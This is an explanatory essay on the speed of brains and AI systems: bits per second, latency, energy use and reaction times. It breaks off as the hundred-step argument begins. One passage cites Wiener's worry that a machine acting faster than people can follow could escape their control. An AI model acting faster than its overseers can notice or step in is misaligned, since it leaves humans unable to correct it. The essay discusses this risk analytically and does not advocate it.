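# Comparing the information throughput, processing speed and energy use of brains and AI systems

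## What does it mean for one mind to be faster than another?

Scientists and engineers have compared the speed of brains and computers since the first electronic computers of the 1940s. They usually compare how often the parts of each system change state, how much information passes through it, how much computation it does and how much energy it uses. People now cite the same figures in arguments about artificial intelligence, often to support the claim that machines will think and decide thousands or millions of times faster than humans.

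One way to compare the speed of a typist and a language model is to have each copy the same page of 480 words, or 2,400 characters. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts an advanced typist at 120 words a minute, so the typist needs four minutes. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is usually a word or part of a word. Tokens average four to five characters in the models studied in *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025), so the page is about 500 tokens long. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it wrote at up to 54 tokens a second, a speed at which 500 tokens take a little over nine seconds. The model also took at least 2.46 seconds to begin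 its answer in those tests, so it would need about 12 seconds in all.

The model is faster, but by how much depends on what one counts.

| What one counts | Typist | Language model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | a few pulses per second from a typical neuron in the cortex | a billion or more clock cycles per second | hundreds of millions |
| Steps | 10 keystrokes per second | 54 tokens per second | about 5 |
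| Output | 10 characters per second | about 260 characters per second | about 26 |
| Finished page | 240 seconds | about 12 seconds | about 20 |

The last row matters to someone who wants the page. Using the first row instead would overstate the machine's lead by a factor of more than ten million.

On longer jobs, writing speed is an even weaker guide to how quickly a model finishes. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times its standard speed. That implies a standard speed of roughly 54 tokens a second, about the same as Astra's. Yet in OpenAI's simulation of OSWorld 2.0, a test in which the model operates a computer, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75. Astra also scored higher, 72.6% against 65.7%. It presumably needed fewer tokens or fewer actions to finish each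 task.

### Parts, operations and energy

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons and, when enough signals arrive together, sends out a spike, an electrical pulse about a millisecond long. Its firing rate is the number of spikes it emits per second, in hertz (Hz). The closest equivalent in a computer is the transistor, an electrically controlled switch. A modern processor has billions of transistors, synchronized by a regular timing signal. The clock rate is the number of cycles this signal completes per second, also in hertz.

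Neither rate measures how much arithmetic gets done, because a chip can do many operations in one cycle. Engineers therefore count how many floating-point operations (additions or multiplications of decimal numbers) a chip can do per second, abbreviated FLOP/s. A chip with 10,000 arithmetic units, each finishing one multiplication and one addition per cycle at 1.5 billion cycles a second, has a capacity of 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Neurons do not work with floating-point numbers, so a FLOP/s figure for a brain is an estimate of what a computer would need to do the same job.

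A joule is a unit of energy, roughly what it takes to lift an apple by a metre. A watt is a unit of power, equal to one joule per second. If a 10-watt device takes 240 seconds to do a task and a 200-watt device takes 12 seconds, the second device is 20 times faster, but both use 2,400 joules.

### Bits and entropy

Characters are an awkward unit of output, since a reader could have guessed many of them. The engineer and mathematician Claude Shannon supplied a better one. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, measured information by how much uncertainty a message removes. One bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities holds. More generally, learning that something of probability p has happened yields log2(1/p) bits, so rare events are more informative than common ones. The average over all the possible outcomes is the entropy:

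H = −Σ p log2 p

A fair coin has two outcomes of probability 1/2, and its entropy is 1 bit. A fair die has six outcomes of probability 1/6, so its entropy is log2 6, or about 2.58 bits. Suppose a reader of a British novel has read as far as "harbo" and gives the next letter a 90% chance of being "u" and a 10% chance of being "r". The entropy is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. This is less than half the coin's entropy, even though both have two possible outcomes, because one letter is much more likely than the other. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely.

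English is very predictable. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.7 bits. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon calculated that the unequal frequencies of letters reduce this to 4.14 bits, knowing the previous letter reduces it to 3.56, and knowing the previous two reduces it to about 3.3. Shannon had no tables for longer letter combinations, so he tested people. A subject guessed an unfamiliar passage one character at a time, hearing the right answer after each miss, and got 89 of 129 characters right. In a variant, subjects kept guessing until they found the correct character. When they could see the preceding 100 letters, their first guess was right 80 times out of 100.

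The list of guess numbers contains the same information as the passage, because an identical guesser could rebuild the passage from it. But the list is mostly ones, so it takes few bits to write down. Shannon used such counts to calculate upper and lower bounds on the information in ordinary English, which he put at roughly one bit per letter.

Language models suit the mathematics of this guessing game better than people do, because a model assigns a probability to every possible next token and nobody has to count guesses. Scheibner and colleagues ran four models on real text and added up log2(1/p) for each token that actually came next. The average is an upper limit on the entropy of the text. With 100 characters of context it lay within Shannon's bounds, and it was still falling slowly at around 10,000 characters. Poetry had more bits per character than web pages or Wikipedia, and its average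 seemed to level off. The number of bits on a page therefore depends on the kind of text and on how much of it the reader has already seen. One bit per character is a round figure, and probably somewhat high for long prose.

Multiplying bits per character by characters per second gives information throughput, the number of bits per second that pass through a system from input to output. For the typist, this is about 10 bits per second, close to what Zheng and Meister find for a wide range of human activities.

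The definition specifies "from input to output" because entropy alone also counts noise. A monkey hitting 26 letter keys at random would produce 4.7 bits per keystroke, well above the typist's one, but its output would be unrelated to the manuscript. Mutual information measures only the part of the output's entropy that depends on the input. It equals the entropy of the output minus the uncertainty about the output that remains for someone who knows the input. Knowing the manuscript doesn't help predict the monkey's keystrokes, so the mutual information is zero. It fully predicts a flawless typist's keystrokes, so in that case the mutual information equals the full entropy of the output. Now suppose a typist copies a random string of zeros and ones and gets one digit in ten wrong. Someone who knows the original still faces a 90-to-10 uncertainty about each copied digit, which is the 0.47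 bits of the "harbo" example, so only 0.53 of a possible 1 bit per digit gets through.

Measuring a person's throughput also requires deciding which differences in the output count. Zheng and Meister point out that a key press may last 91 or 92 milliseconds, and that measuring typing more and more finely would keep raising its entropy. They treat this difference as noise because it doesn't change the text. In a piano performance, the timing and force of a key press matter, so counting them would give a different throughput for the same hand movements. Behavioural throughput is the information throughput of a whole person doing a task, counting only differences in output that matter to that task.

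### Latency, throughput and work that cannot be split

Latency is the time from an input, or from the previous step, to the result. Throughput is how much gets done per second. One mind can have lower latency than another but also lower throughput. For example, if a thousand slow workers each need an hour to write a page and one fast worker needs a minute, the thousand finish 1,000 pages in an hour and the fast worker finishes 60. But a customer who needs one particular page waits a minute for the fast worker and an hour for any of the thousand.

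A thousand workers can copy a page almost immediately if each takes a few words. Copying is parallel work, meaning that its pieces can be done at the same time. Extra workers don't help with a proof in which every line uses the line before, because that work is serial. Its pace depends on serial speed, the number of steps per second a system can take when each step needs the result of the last.

Real systems combine parallel and serial processing. A language model computes each token with an enormous number of simultaneous multiplications, but it ordinarily has to finish one token before starting the next. In people, the million nerve fibres leaving each eye carry signals in parallel, but even chess grandmasters examine candidate moves one at a time, as Zheng and Meister note.

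Companies that sell access to language models serve many users at once, so the difference between latency and throughput matters in practice. In its load tests, Artificial Analysis raises the number of simultaneous requests until the system's total output stops growing, and reports that total separately from the speed of each request. A system that answers 64 requests at once, each at 50 tokens a second, produces 3,200 tokens a second in total, but each user receives only 50.

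Latency has several definitions. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* distinguishes the time to the first token from the time to the first token of the answer, because many models write out their reasoning before answering. It also lists end-to-end time, which runs to the last token. The IETF's *LLM Benchmarking Terminology* (2026), a working draft, includes delays outside the model, such as network transmission and queueing, in the time to first token, and notes that queueing may account for most of that time under heavy load.

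### Von Neumann's comparison and Wiener's worry

The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped design the first generation of electronic computers, set out the classic version of the comparison in *The Computer and the Brain*. The book grew out of lectures that Yale University invited him to give in the spring of 1956, according to his widow Klara's preface, reproduced in MacTutor's *Von Neumann Silliman lectures*. He died before finishing it, and Yale published the manuscript in 1958.

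Von Neumann compared speeds by how soon a component can act again after acting once. He put this at around a hundredth of a second for a neuron, mostly recovery time, and between a millionth and a ten-millionth of a second for the vacuum tubes and transistors of the 1950s, which made the electronic components 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. He also estimated that the brain ran on about 10 watts for some 10 billion neurons, or a billionth of a watt each, while a transistor used a tenth of a watt and a tube 5 to 10 watts. This gave the neuron an advantage of 100 million to a billion in power use, and its advantage in size was about the same. Dividing this advantage by the electronics' advantage in speed, he concluded that brain tissue could perform about 10,000 times as many elementary actions per second as electronics of equal volume or power.

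He had limited trust in the division because it assumes that many slow parts can replace a few fast ones, while some operations have to wait for the results of others. He expected large brains to be highly parallel and large computers to be more nearly serial, and thought the two would need different methods to solve the same problem. Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient* draws much the same contrast. The contrast fits an ordinary program that runs one instruction after another, but it fits the chips behind language models much less well, since they get most of their capacity from doing thousands of operations at once.

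Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that a machine can escape people's control without being more intelligent than they are, simply by acting faster than they can understand what it is doing. Because humans are slow, he wrote, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified". People might still be able to switch the machine off, but not learn in time that they should.

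Whether machines will decide faster than people can follow depends on two latencies, the time the machine takes to do something irreversible and the time people take to notice, understand and step in. In one of Wiener's examples, which involves no fast electronics, a factory programmed for maximum output keeps making bottles, and its owner goes bankrupt before finding out that production should have stopped six months earlier.

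## How many bits per second does a person take in and act on?

How much information people can take in and act on each second partly determines how soon they can notice what a machine is doing, understand it and step in. The best-known estimate, from Zheng and Meister, is about 10 bits per second. They gathered typing data, laboratory studies and world records from most of the past century and converted them all to bits per second, without running experiments of their own.

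To make the conversion, they divide the entropy of the actions that matter to a task by the time taken. For the typist copying English, this gives:

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Expert typists slow down sharply when they copy random letters instead of English. If finger speed set the limit, they would type both equally fast. A random letter carries 4.7 bits and a letter of English about one, so the slowdown fits a limit on information better than a limit on movement. However, typists have also had far more practice with the letter sequences of real words, which may explain part of the slowdown.

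Most people type well below 120 words a minute. In the Finnish study behind that figure, 168,000 volunteers averaged 51 words a minute, according to The New York Times (2024). That is about 4 bits per second. Zheng and Meister estimate capacity, the highest rate a person can reach with suitable material and practice. People get close to it at work or in competition but seldom at other times.

### Records in looking and remembering

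In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves the cube from memory, so looking and moving happen at separate times. Tommy Cherry set a record of 12.78 seconds in 2023, including about 5.5 seconds of looking. The cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits (the base-2 logarithm of that number). Cherry therefore took in about 11.8 bits per second while looking. Competitors generally spend about as long solving as looking, which suggests that the hands are not a severe bottleneck.

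Cherry had to remember the cube for only a few seconds. Zheng and Meister use memory contests to see whether a longer wait changes the rate. In Speed Cards, contestants study a shuffled deck for as long as they like, but can't start recalling it until five minutes after they first saw it. A deck has about 2^226 possible orders, and the 2018 record holder learned one in 12.74 seconds, a rate of 17.7 bits per second. In 5 Minute Binary, contestants memorize zeros and ones, and the record of 1,467 digits in 300 seconds is a rate of 4.9 bits per second. Waiting minutes instead of seconds evidently doesn't change the rate dramatically.

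Pure thought is harder to time. Zheng and Meister use the game Twenty Questions, in which one player thinks of something and another tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Twenty questions can distinguish about a million things (2^20), so if the guesser usually wins, the thinker's choice contained at most about 20 bits. The thinker took a few seconds to choose, which again suggests 10 bits per second or less, but the argument is loose because nobody times the choice.

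These are the rates they collected:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the top level | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Moving the arm quickly between targets | 10 to 12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
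| Memorizing a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Recognizing objects | 30 to 50 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 |

The median rate is between 11 and 12 bits per second, but the highest rates are about ten times the lowest. Some of this spread comes from how Zheng and Meister did the calculations. They expect their estimates to be right to within a factor of two.

The Tetris figure of 7 bits per second looks too low. It is based on the T-shaped piece, which a player can place in up to 4 × 9 = 36 ways, and a top speed of three to four pieces a second. A choice among 36 equally likely placements carries 5.2 bits, so the upper limit should be 16 to 21 bits per second. The published figure appears to come from multiplying the 36 placements by the speed before taking the logarithm, since log2(36 × 3.5) is almost exactly 7.

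Zheng and Meister's figure of 28 to 45 bits per second for reading is probably too high. They base it on eye movements. A reader's gaze rests on one spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and covers seven to nine letters, which gives 28 to 45 characters per second, and they count one bit per character. Measured reading speeds are lower. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) puts the average for non-fiction at 238 words a minute, or about 20 bits per second at five characters a word and one bit per character. Fast readers can skim 700 words a minute, but they understand less of what they read.

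The object recognition figure comes from a 1956 experiment in which the engineer George Sziklai showed 50 people frames of 16 line drawings for half a second each. Most viewers could name two of the objects. Sziklai treated each name as a choice among 1,000 common nouns, or 10 bits, so two names in half a second make 40 bits per second. Viewers may well have kept identifying objects after the frame disappeared, in which case the true rate is lower.

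### Hick, Hyman, Fitts and Coupé

Psychologists began measuring people in bits soon after Shannon defined the unit. In an experiment that William Hick published in 1952, participants watched between two and ten lamps and pressed the matching key when one lit up. Their reaction times grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps. Ray Hyman repeated the experiment a year later with the choices expressed in bits, and the results fell on a straight line:

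T = a + bH

Here T is the reaction time, H is the entropy of the choice in bits, a is a fixed delay and b is the extra time for each extra bit. Going from two equally likely lamps to four adds one bit, as does going from four to eight, so each change adds b to the reaction time. The rate of 5 bits per second corresponds to a b of 0.2 seconds. This rate ignores the fixed delay, so it overstates how many bits per second a person processes in a single choice. Zheng and Meister report that later experiments of this kind gave rates from a few bits per second to about ten.

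Paul Fitts applied the same idea to movement in 1954. *Interactive Inference* (2025) explains that in both cases, researchers multiply the difficulty of a task in bits by a measured time per bit to estimate how long it will take. Fitts defined the difficulty of hitting a target as log2(2D/W), where D is the distance to the target and W is its width. Doubling the distance or halving the width adds one bit. A target 2 cm wide and 16 cm away has a difficulty of log2 16, or 4 bits, so someone who reaches it in 0.4 seconds is working at 10 bits per second. Fitts's participants moved their forearms back and forth between targets in four tasks, and at their best they reached 10 to 12 bits per second in all four. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports a lower rate of 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second for people pointing with a computer mouse.

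In 2019, Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated the information rate of speech in 17 languages by multiplying each language's information density by the rate at which people speak it. Faster speech tended to be less dense, and the product came out at about 39 bits per second across the languages. This is about three times Zheng and Meister's rate for listening to English, but most of the difference comes from the method. Zheng and Meister take a recommended narration speed of 160 words a minute and use Shannon's estimate of one bit per character, which assumes that the listener makes full use of context. Coupé and colleagues acknowledge in their methods section that their figure includes much of the redundancy that context would remove. Speech is therefore weak evidence that people can process much more than 10 bits per second.

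### What the senses send to the brain

To measure the information in a neuron's signals, researchers record its output while they vary a stimulus, and again while they repeat one stimulus many times. Any variation across the repeats is noise, which they subtract from the total variation to get the mutual information between stimulus and response.

The cones are the cells in the eye that do almost all of our seeing in daylight. A cone responds to light with a smoothly varying voltage. Zheng and Meister put its range at about 100 millivolts and its noise at about 1 millivolt, so it has roughly 100 distinguishable levels. Cones are slow, with a bandwidth of only about 20 Hz. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the capacity of such a channel:

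C = B log2(1 + S/N)

B is the bandwidth and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. Power goes up with the square of voltage, so a voltage ratio of 100 means a power ratio of 10,000. The capacity is then 20 × 13.3, or about 270 bits per second. A signal with a bandwidth of 20 Hz can take 40 independent values a second, and each choice among 100 levels carries 6.6 bits, which gives the same answer. One eye has about 6 million cones, so their total capacity is about 1.6 billion bits per second.

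Most other neurons communicate in spikes. One spike looks much like another, so the information lies in when the spikes occur. Researchers often measure it by building a filter that reconstructs the stimulus from the spikes, then calculating the mutual information between the reconstruction and the real stimulus. For many kinds of neuron, the result is between 1 and 4 bits per spike, and Zheng and Meister use 2.

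Each optic nerve has about a million fibres. Experimenters can drive them at an average of 50 spikes per second with especially strong stimuli. At 2 bits per spike, that gives the optic nerve a capacity of 100 million bits per second, less than a tenth of what the cones could supply. The retina therefore compresses the image a good deal before it reaches the brain.

Recordings from guinea pigs give a lower estimate. Xie and Alanwar describe how researchers recorded from seven types of ganglion cell, the retinal cells whose fibres make up the optic nerve, and estimated that the animal's whole retina sends about 875,000 bits per second. Scaling this up to the million ganglion cells in a human eye gives roughly 10^7 bits per second. This is about 10 bits per second for each fibre, compared with the 100 assumed in the higher estimate.

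Figures for the other senses are rougher. Xie and Alanwar quote estimates from the 1980s of 10^6 bits per second for touch, 10^5 each for hearing and smell, and 10^3 for taste. Nobody has produced a modern total for touch. Vision accounts for most of the input by any of these figures.

### How large is the gap?

The senses take in roughly 10^9 bits per second, of which 10 reach behaviour. Zheng and Meister call the ratio of these rates, 10^8, the sifting number and suggest that it may be the largest unexplained number in brain science.

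The ratio depends heavily on where one measures the input. It falls to 10^7 with the optic nerve's 10^8 bits per second, and to 10^6 with the guinea-pig estimate. Combining the guinea-pig estimate with a reading rate of 40 bits per second gives 250,000. The cone figure of 1.6 gigabits per second is a capacity, which the cones would reach only if each received its own strong, fast-changing signal. In an ordinary scene, neighbouring cones receive much the same light. When someone looks at a page, the ratio is probably closer to a million, which is still large enough to need explaining.

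A deeper problem with the ratio is that Zheng and Meister count input and output by different rules. They count only the output that matters to the task, but their input includes every distinguishable voltage in every cone, even those produced by the grain of the paper and the colour of the desk.

The bit rate of speech depends heavily on what is counted. Xie and Alanwar cite a calculation in which CD-quality sound delivers 705,600 bits per second to one ear. Telephone systems transmit intelligible speech at between 4,750 and 23,850 bits per second. If only the words count, the rate is 13 or 39, depending on the method. Much of the factor of 10^8 comes from comparing a count of everything with a count of only what matters. The scientific puzzle is how the brain finds what matters so quickly in so much material, and why it then handles so little of it at once.

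### The serial bottleneck

Zheng and Meister reject the explanation that the brain needs huge numbers of neurons because each one is unreliable. A fibre in the optic nerve can signal when the feature it responds to appears, to within a millisecond, and the activity of a single neuron in a monkey's cortex can distinguish two images as accurately as the whole monkey can. A typical neuron in the cortex fires a few times a second, and at 2 bits per spike it transmits about as much information per second as the entire person. Brains also don't seem to have many spare neurons. At each point in a primate's visual field there is just one cell of each type, with very little overlap.

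They put much more weight on the difference between parallel and serial processing. The first visual area of the cortex has about 10,000 modules, each with around 100,000 neurons, and the modules analyse different patches of the image at the same time. Decisions, however, seem to be made one at a time. The classic evidence is the psychological refractory period, a delay that appears when two tasks compete. In a typical experiment, a participant hears a tone and then sees a letter, and has to press a different key in response to each. The sooner the letter follows the tone, the longer the response to the letter is delayed, as though the second decision had to wait for the first. *Artificial Stupidity* lists this delay as one of three bottlenecks, along with the attentional blink (a lapse in noticing a second item soon after a first) and the small capacity of short-term visual memory.

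A listener at a noisy party can follow one voice but not two or three at once, although the ears pick up all of them. Experiments indicate that the brain selects one speaker before it has divided the sound into words.

Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would be smaller if people had a thousand parallel thoughts, each at 10 bits per second. Those thoughts would total 10,000 bits per second, leaving a ratio of 10^5. But a system that does one thing at a time isn't necessarily slow, as early computers demonstrate. A serial mind could in principle make a thousand decisions a second. The serial bottleneck explains why people's rates don't add up across tasks, but not why the single channel runs at 10 bits per second.

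Psychologists often attribute the bottleneck to a limited resource for which tasks compete. In The Transmitter's interview *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister called this idea "almost comically unspecific", because nobody has identified the resource. A shortage of neurons is very unlikely to be the cause. Zheng and Meister point to a simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons that reproduces many features of how macaque monkeys make simple perceptual decisions. A fruit fly controls all its behavior, including flying, courting and fighting, with fewer than 200,000 neurons. The human prefrontal cortex, which contributes to planning and choosing, has about a billion, roughly 5,000 times as many as the fly.

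They consider two other ideas more promising. One is that human thought reuses machinery from the earliest nervous systems, which probably steered animals towards food. An animal can take only one path at a time, so thought may have inherited the same restriction. Memory champions offer a hint of this, since they typically memorize long lists by imagining a walk through a familiar place and leaving the items along the route. The idea makes the restriction less surprising but doesn't identify the circuits that impose it.

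The other idea is that the billion neurons are there for switching between tasks. Making tea involves about 45 brief subtasks, and a driver looks from the road to the mirror to the speedometer within a couple of seconds, needing a different few bits each time. Rerouting information several times a second might take far more circuitry than any one of the subtasks. Most experiments would miss this, because they have an animal or a person repeat one simple choice hundreds of times. *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* (Neith) describes a plan to look for it by recording from individual neurons in epilepsy patients while they drive a simulated car. These patients already have electrodes in their frontal cortex for medical reasons.

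### Does keeping your balance count?

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected in The New York Times that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. Sauerbrei said that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". In 2025, Sauerbrei and J. Andrew Pruszynski published a commentary in *Nature Neuroscience* titled *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (Cook, 2026) cites the commentary as an example of resistance to the estimate.

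Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has a commercial interest in the question, estimates the information in a person's posture at about 465 bits per second. It takes 14 groups of joints, allows each 10 positions and samples them 10 times a second. Treating every position as equally likely and independent of the rest gives 3.32 bits per reading, or 14 × 3.32 × 10 bits per second. But joints move together, and a knee's position now is a very good guide to its position a tenth of a second later, so the true entropy must be far lower for 10 positions per joint. Measuring more joints more finely would raise it again.

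Entropy is also the wrong quantity here, because much of the variation in posture is noise, like the exact duration of a key press. Measuring balance the way Zheng and Meister measure typing would mean disturbing people as they stood or walked and calculating how much information their corrections contained about the disturbances. They did something similar with published data from an experiment in which researchers tethered a fruit fly, rotated the scene around it and recorded how hard it tried to turn. The turning force contained only 0.62 bits per second about the rotation, a hundredth of what a single neuron in a fly's visual system transmits about the same kind of stimulus. This result covers one direction of steering in an insect that couldn't move freely, so it doesn't establish the throughput of human walking, but it suggests that a fast reflex can have a low throughput.

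Even if Paradromics' 465 bits per second were right, the ratio of input to output would still be about 2 million. Sauerbrei accepts the central claim about conscious tasks and memories, calling the argument "pretty airtight". The disagreement is mostly over whether 10 bits per second describes the brain or only its deliberate choices. Sauerbrei has the better case here, because Zheng and Meister present that figure as the throughput of a human being, yet nearly every entry in their table is something a person does on purpose.

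### What people see and learn without noticing

People may also perceive more than 10 bits per second without showing it in their behaviour. A glance at a room seems to reveal sharp, colourful detail everywhere, which would require a far higher rate. Zheng and Meister reply that this detail is an illusion. Resolution and colour vision fall off steeply a few degrees from the centre of gaze, which readers can check by staring at one letter on this page and trying to read the words around it. The rest of the scene seems sharp because each part becomes sharp when we look at it. As another test, Zheng and Meister suggest asking dinner guests to close their eyes and describe the table.

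The dinner-table test measures what people can report afterwards, which may be less than what they saw. There is little evidence that people retain much more. In a 1970 study, one person apparently memorized patterns of 10,000 dots after viewing them for two minutes and combined them with other patterns shown on a different day. That would require nearly 100 bits per second, but Zheng and Meister know of no later study that supports it. They also discuss an artist who draws detailed cityscapes after a helicopter ride. Correctly remembering 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, would take 10,000 bits, or only 4 bits per second over a 45-minute flight.

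Information might also shape the brain without ever becoming available to report. But an experiment with kittens shows that such a change can require little information. The kittens were raised among vertical stripes, so they saw edges only within about 20 degrees of the vertical, and the wiring of their visual cortex changed. Narrowing the range of orientations from 180 degrees to 40 provides only log2(180/40), or about 2 bits, because the same change applies everywhere in the visual field and the brain doesn't have to learn it separately for each point. Neith quotes Meister as saying that fast unconscious learning is possible in principle but that "there's no actual known counterexample" to the limit.

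The kitten calculation covers one simple statistic of the visual world. It doesn't measure how much a child picks up unconsciously about faces, accents or the way objects fall, which matters for the paper's claim about storage in the brain. At 10 bits per second, day and night for 100 years, a person would acquire about 3 × 10^10 bits, or less than 4 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister estimate that specifying the strengths of all the brain's synapses, the connections between its neurons, would take about 50 terabytes. They conclude that the brain has room for extremely wasteful storage. If unconscious learning is faster than they think, the storage may be less wasteful than these figures suggest.

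### Few bits can take a lot of work

A person can do a lot of computation while producing output at a low rate. Suppose a chess player thinks for five minutes and chooses one of 32 equally likely moves. The choice carries 5 bits, so the rate is 0.017 bits per second. A player who answers within a second by following a crude rule could have a rate 300 times higher and still lose every game, because information throughput measures how many alternatives a choice rules out, not how good the choice is.

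Zheng and Meister give the example of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. It uses 650,000 artificial neurons to reduce 1.2 million bits of image to a 10-bit label. Nearly all of its computation goes into selecting which information to discard. They argue that AlexNet is tiny compared with the brain, equivalent to a few square millimetres of cortex, and that people ought to have room for many such networks running in parallel. This is a fair argument against attributing the bottleneck to a lack of neurons. It is weaker as an estimate of what thinking requires, because labelling a photograph and choosing between two moving patterns are much easier than planning a journey or following an argument.

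In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) suggests how such a slow rate can support rich behaviour. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few decisions a second about which face to turn. Each turn also requires gripping, balancing forces between fingers and correcting by touch, but the spinal cord, the cerebellum (a part of the brain that coordinates movement) and practised motor routines largely handle these. On this view, the 10 bits per second are the goals a person selects, and the rest of the nervous system and the body fill in the details. Similarly, a few words can convey a lot because speaker and listener already share a language, a situation and a history. Xie and Alanwar compare a word to an index into a codebook that both people have. The word "car" takes a few bytes to send, but the listener already knows what a car is.

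Jiang leaves open whether people also have a faster inner stream of plans and meanings that they never express. Cube inspection and card memorizing are evidence against this, since hand speed hardly limits either task and people do both at about the usual rate. But both tasks require people to remember what they have seen, so neither measurement would detect faster thoughts that people forgot immediately.

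## How fast do neurons, perception and reactions run?

A person's response time to a single event, such as a warning light, depends on how long signals take to travel from the eye through the brain to the hand. Rates in bits per second don't show this delay because they are averages over seconds or minutes.

### From eye to hand

A reaction to light begins in the eye's cones, which take tens of milliseconds to respond because a photon changes only one molecule and the cell must amplify that change chemically. Dim light makes the delay longer. *Multiple Visual Latency* notes that people see a dark stimulus up to several tens of milliseconds later than a bright one. Hearing starts faster because sound waves pull open channels in inner-ear cells, so the auditory nerve can respond within a few milliseconds.

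The signal travels from the retina as millisecond-long spikes, at a speed that depends on the fibre. Thin, bare fibres conduct at around 1 metre per second, while thick fibres wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulating sheath, reach about 100. People can feel this difference when they stub a toe, because the sharp pain arrives first through insulated fibres and the dull ache follows a second or more later through bare ones. In an insulated fibre, speed rises in proportion to diameter but volume rises with the square of diameter, so doubling the speed takes about four times the volume.

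Differences in fibre thickness also help to synchronize signals. A study of the human retina, reported by Neuroscience News, found that longer fibres are thicker and carry signals faster, so signals from different parts of the retina arrive within a few milliseconds of each other.

At the end of the fibre, the signal crosses a synapse. Usually the spike releases a chemical that acts on the next neuron after half a millisecond to a millisecond. But a neuron normally needs input from many others before it fires, so the step from one neuron's spike to the next neuron's takes several milliseconds. Some neurons have direct electrical connections with almost no delay.

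Once the cortex has triggered a response, spikes take about 20 milliseconds to reach the hand. Most of this is distance, since a metre of fibre at 60 metres per second takes 17 milliseconds. The muscle then has to build up enough force to move the finger. Rough textbook values for the whole journey are:

| Stage | Milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Cones and other retinal cells respond | 20 to 40 |
| Spikes reach the visual cortex | 10 to 20 |
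| Cortex detects the light and triggers the press | 50 to 100 |
| Spikes travel from the motor cortex to the hand | 20 |
| Muscle builds up force and moves the finger | 30 to 50 |
| Total | 130 to 230 |

The cortical figure is the least certain. It assumes five to ten steps of about 10 milliseconds each.

Measured reaction times fit this total fairly well. In the 19th century, Francis Galton found that young people reacted to a visual signal in less than 190 milliseconds, according to *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015). Recent large studies have found considerably longer times, which Woods and colleagues attribute partly to delays in the computers used for testing. *The Effects of Repeated Testing, Simulated Malingering, and Traumatic Brain Injury* reports a delay of 18 milliseconds in its own equipment. The robotics paper *Smart Sensing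 and Adaptive Reasoning for Enabling Industrial Robots* quotes average reaction times of 250 milliseconds to sight, 170 to sound and 150 to touch. People react more slowly to sight than to sound partly because the retina is slow to respond.

Researchers can time the stages of a reaction by recording brain activity. In *Stimulus-dependent deliberation process leading to a specific motor action*, they recorded a response over the visual cortex about 110 milliseconds after an arrow appeared, and participants pressed a key at about 265 milliseconds. Nerve and muscle account for some 50 to 70 of the 155 milliseconds in between, which leaves roughly 85 to 105 for the brain to turn the visual signal into a motor command. Instantaneous nerve fibres would save perhaps 30 milliseconds in total, because most of the delay comes from cells responding to their inputs.

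### Maximum rate, average rate and precision

A neuron's speed can mean its maximum firing rate, its average firing rate or the precision of its spike timing. After a spike, a neuron can't fire again for about a millisecond, so its maximum rate is below 1,000 spikes per second. Few neurons come close to this, and a few hundred is already fast. The average rate in the cortex is far lower, around one spike per second, mainly because spikes use a lot of energy. Estimates range from less than one to the few per second that Zheng and Meister give. The timing of a single spike can be precise to about a millisecond, as in the optic nerve.

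Someone could therefore say that the brain runs at 1 Hz, a few hundred hertz or 1,000 Hz, depending on whether they use a neuron's average firing rate, its maximum rate or the precision of its timing. The average rate measures how heavily the brain uses the neuron. A low average doesn't mean a slow response, just as a smoke alarm that sounds once a year may still go off within seconds of a fire. The maximum rate measures how soon the neuron can fire again, and precision measures how small a difference in timing can carry information.

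Large groups of neurons can also respond much sooner than the average firing rate of each neuron would suggest. If 1,000 neurons each fire about once a second at unrelated times, the group produces a spike every millisecond on average. When their shared input suddenly gets stronger, some of them are already close to firing and respond almost at once. The neurons they connect to can detect the change without waiting a second for any particular cell to fire.

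The brain's timing can be more precise than the duration of a spike. To locate a sound, the brain uses microsecond differences in arrival time between the two ears. A listener still needs much longer than microseconds to respond, because turning the head towards the sound involves the usual chain of synapses, fibres and muscles. For the same reason, none of these figures is a good counterpart to a processor's clock rate.

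### The hundred-step argument

The time a neuron takes to respond limits how many steps in a row can fit into a quick mental act. In 1982 the computer scientists Feldman and Ballard proposed modeling thought on networks of many simple units working in parallel, instead of on conventional serial computers. This limit was one of the main arguments for the approach, known as connectionism.
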